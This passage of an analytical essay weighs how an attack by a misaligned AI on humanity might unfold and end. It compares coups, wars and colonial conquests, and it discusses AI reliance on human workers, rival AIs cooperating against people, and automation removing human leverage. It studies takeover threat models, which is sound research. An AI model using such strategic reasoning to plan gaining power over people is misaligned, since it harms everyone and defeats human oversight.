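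| You fight a total war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| You fight a limited war | 0 | 0.4 |

The numbers are your payoffs, and the other side faces the same choice. Both sides do best if both show restraint. But with these payoffs, restraint is the better choice only if you think the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to show it too. Without familiar limits, both sides may be less confident than that.

Goldstein writes mainly about how such a war would start and escalate, but surrender is also a bargain, so the same obstacles would make the war harder to end. This supports the sceptic's view, since people who cannot trust an offer have reason to fight on. It also suggests that the attacker would be less willing to settle for a limited victory. Weisiger found the same combination in the longest wars between states.

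Goldstein limits his argument to AI with roughly human-level power. He thinks models of strategy don't apply when one side is vastly stronger, just as they don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills. A sceptic therefore cannot use his account to predict what would follow an attack by the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

### Work that people still do

An essay for AI Impacts, a research group, argues that defeating the other side is not enough to win a conflict, because both sides can lose. AI systems need electricity and computer chips, and they depend on people to run power stations and make replacement parts. An AI that suddenly killed everyone on Earth in a society like today's would probably doom itself as well.

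As long as this is true, an AI would need a working human economy after its attack, and so would have to consolidate its control in the ordinary way. Like Pizarro, it would depend on people who could refuse to work, or, like the Americans who took over Saddam's ministries, it might find the offices empty. The sceptical argument is strongest here, because people could resist without an army, and engineers could do serious harm by staying at home.

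There are two replies. The first is that an AI might need far less than the present economy produces. Most electricity now goes to human uses, and an AI would not have to replace every industry before attacking if it were confident that it could rebuild what it needed later. This might be true, but relying on untested machinery would be dangerous for the AI. The second is that AI may not depend on human workers for long. Companies want robots that do physical work, and each task they automate is one fewer that people could refuse to do. This dependence therefore protects people for now, but commercial competition is likely to erode that protection.

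An AI might also choose to rely on people even when it had an alternative, since allies are useful. Human helpers would then have some leverage over it, as the Tlaxcalans had over Cortés until the war was won.

### An attack without a rehearsal

Israel's pilots had trained for years to destroy Egypt's air force. Nobody could train in the same way for an attack on the whole world, because the first full test would be the attack itself. Germany in 1941 and Russia in 2022 had practised many parts of their plans, and still failed because an assumption about the victim was wrong. Kokotajlo's explanation of the conquests relies heavily on experience, but he admits that no AI would have experience of taking over the world. He suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this.

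In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article about the military use of AI, Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue that machine learning makes prediction easier, but that predictions are useful only with good data and sound judgement about what matters. Both are often missing in war, so they expect armies that adopt AI to face friction and uncertainty, not to fight rapid robotic wars with decisive results. Companies have since built AI agents that plan and act over long periods, which makes it harder to assume that humans will always supply the judgement. Their point about data is more likely to remain true, because no records exist of how eight billion people respond to an attack by AI, and even a very intelligent planner would lack them.

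According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers' safety tests on weaker systems to testing a Mars probe only on Earth, where the faults that matter may not appear. An attacking AI could have the same problem, because its plan may contain faults that appear only once the attack has begun. But people would get no second chance if the plan worked, while an AI that failed might leave copies of itself or successors to try again.

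Smaller attacks could also warn the victim. In the story about Sable, intelligence agencies that detect its cyberattacks blame human hackers, and nobody suspects that an AI started the plague that follows. Kraus finds this implausible and thinks visible disruptions before superintelligence arrives could push governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity is not good at responding to shocks. The United States did respond quickly after Pearl Harbor and 11 September, but in both cases it soon knew who had attacked it.

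### Rival AIs and the argument from numbers

Some accounts of AI catastrophe assume that one AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power great enough to dominate the world. Barnett doubts this is likely. Wealth among people, power among states and revenue among companies are all unequally distributed, but one person, state or company rarely has as much as 80 per cent of the total. He expects many AIs with different goals to compete with one another and with people. He thinks most of them would do better by trading within a legal system than by starting a war, which would waste resources and which they might lose.

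The bargaining model partly supports this last point. If the prize were control of the world's resources for a very long time, a war might destroy only a tiny share of it. *d* would then be small, and so would the range of deals that both sides preferred to fighting.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks numbers would decide the outcome. He assumed that companies would build an AI with roughly human abilities in the 2030s, and estimated that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year. That would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to pay for more. He argues that if they worked together against people, a balance of power between companies or countries would not help, because only the total strength of AIs relative to that of humans would matter.

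The disagreement is therefore about whether AIs would cooperate with each other. Barnett thinks their ability to do so would grow gradually, so people could see the danger coming. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares, replying to a similar argument, say nobody would know how to keep any of the AIs on the human side, and that the AIs might agree among themselves and leave people out. Kraus answers that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent this. Copies of one system might cooperate more easily than systems from rival companies, but no one has shown that even copies would cooperate.

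Rivalry among AIs might not protect people either. An AI that expected a competitor to overtake it might attack before it was ready, as Japan did in 1941. The first attack would then be more likely to fail, but an attack would also be more likely to happen. And if two AIs fought each other, people might be no better off than the towns around Tenochtitlan, which had to choose a side and lost their independence either way.

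Karnofsky's argument is about who would win in the end and, like Kokotajlo's, does not require resistance to stop at once. He compares the AIs to a discontented population that avoids hopeless uprisings and waits until it can act together. Facing as many AIs as he describes would make a long human resistance less likely to succeed, but it doesn't follow that a single blow would end it.

### Coups, wars or conquests

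A forecaster's base rate for an AI attack depends largely on which past events they judge to be similar.

| Comparison | How soon resistance usually ended | What would make the comparison fit |
|---|---|---|
| Coups | Often within a day, when the attempt succeeded | Soldiers, officials or machines already inside the state that obey the AI |
| Wars between states | Within three months in about a third of cases, often through a deal | Governments that can accept terms, and an AI that offers them |
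| Colonial conquests | After years or decades | An AI that starts small and gathers allies |

People who agree about every historical case can still reach very different estimates for an attack by AI, depending on which cases they think it would resemble. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of resistance ending within a year is 60 per cent if the attack resembles a coup, 15 per cent if it resembles a war between states and 5 per cent if it resembles a colonial conquest. Someone who gives these comparisons weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent gets an overall chance of 41 per cent. Someone who weights them at 10, 40 and 50 per cent gets 14.5 per cent, about a third of the first estimate.

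Barnett's base rate for decisive strategic advantage has the same problem. One company or country rarely holds most of the power among its peers, but humans do among species, and gorillas have no say in what happens to their forests. Species are the better comparison if an AI is as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals, and countries are the better one if AIs are strong but need to trade.

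The best historical guide to an attack by AI will depend partly on how much work ministries and companies automate. While people staff the armies, ministries and power stations, an AI attacking from outside would be more like a foreign invader, and the record of long resistance would be a better guide. If governments hand those jobs to AI systems, the attack would be more like a coup by insiders, the kind of blow that has most often succeeded in a day.
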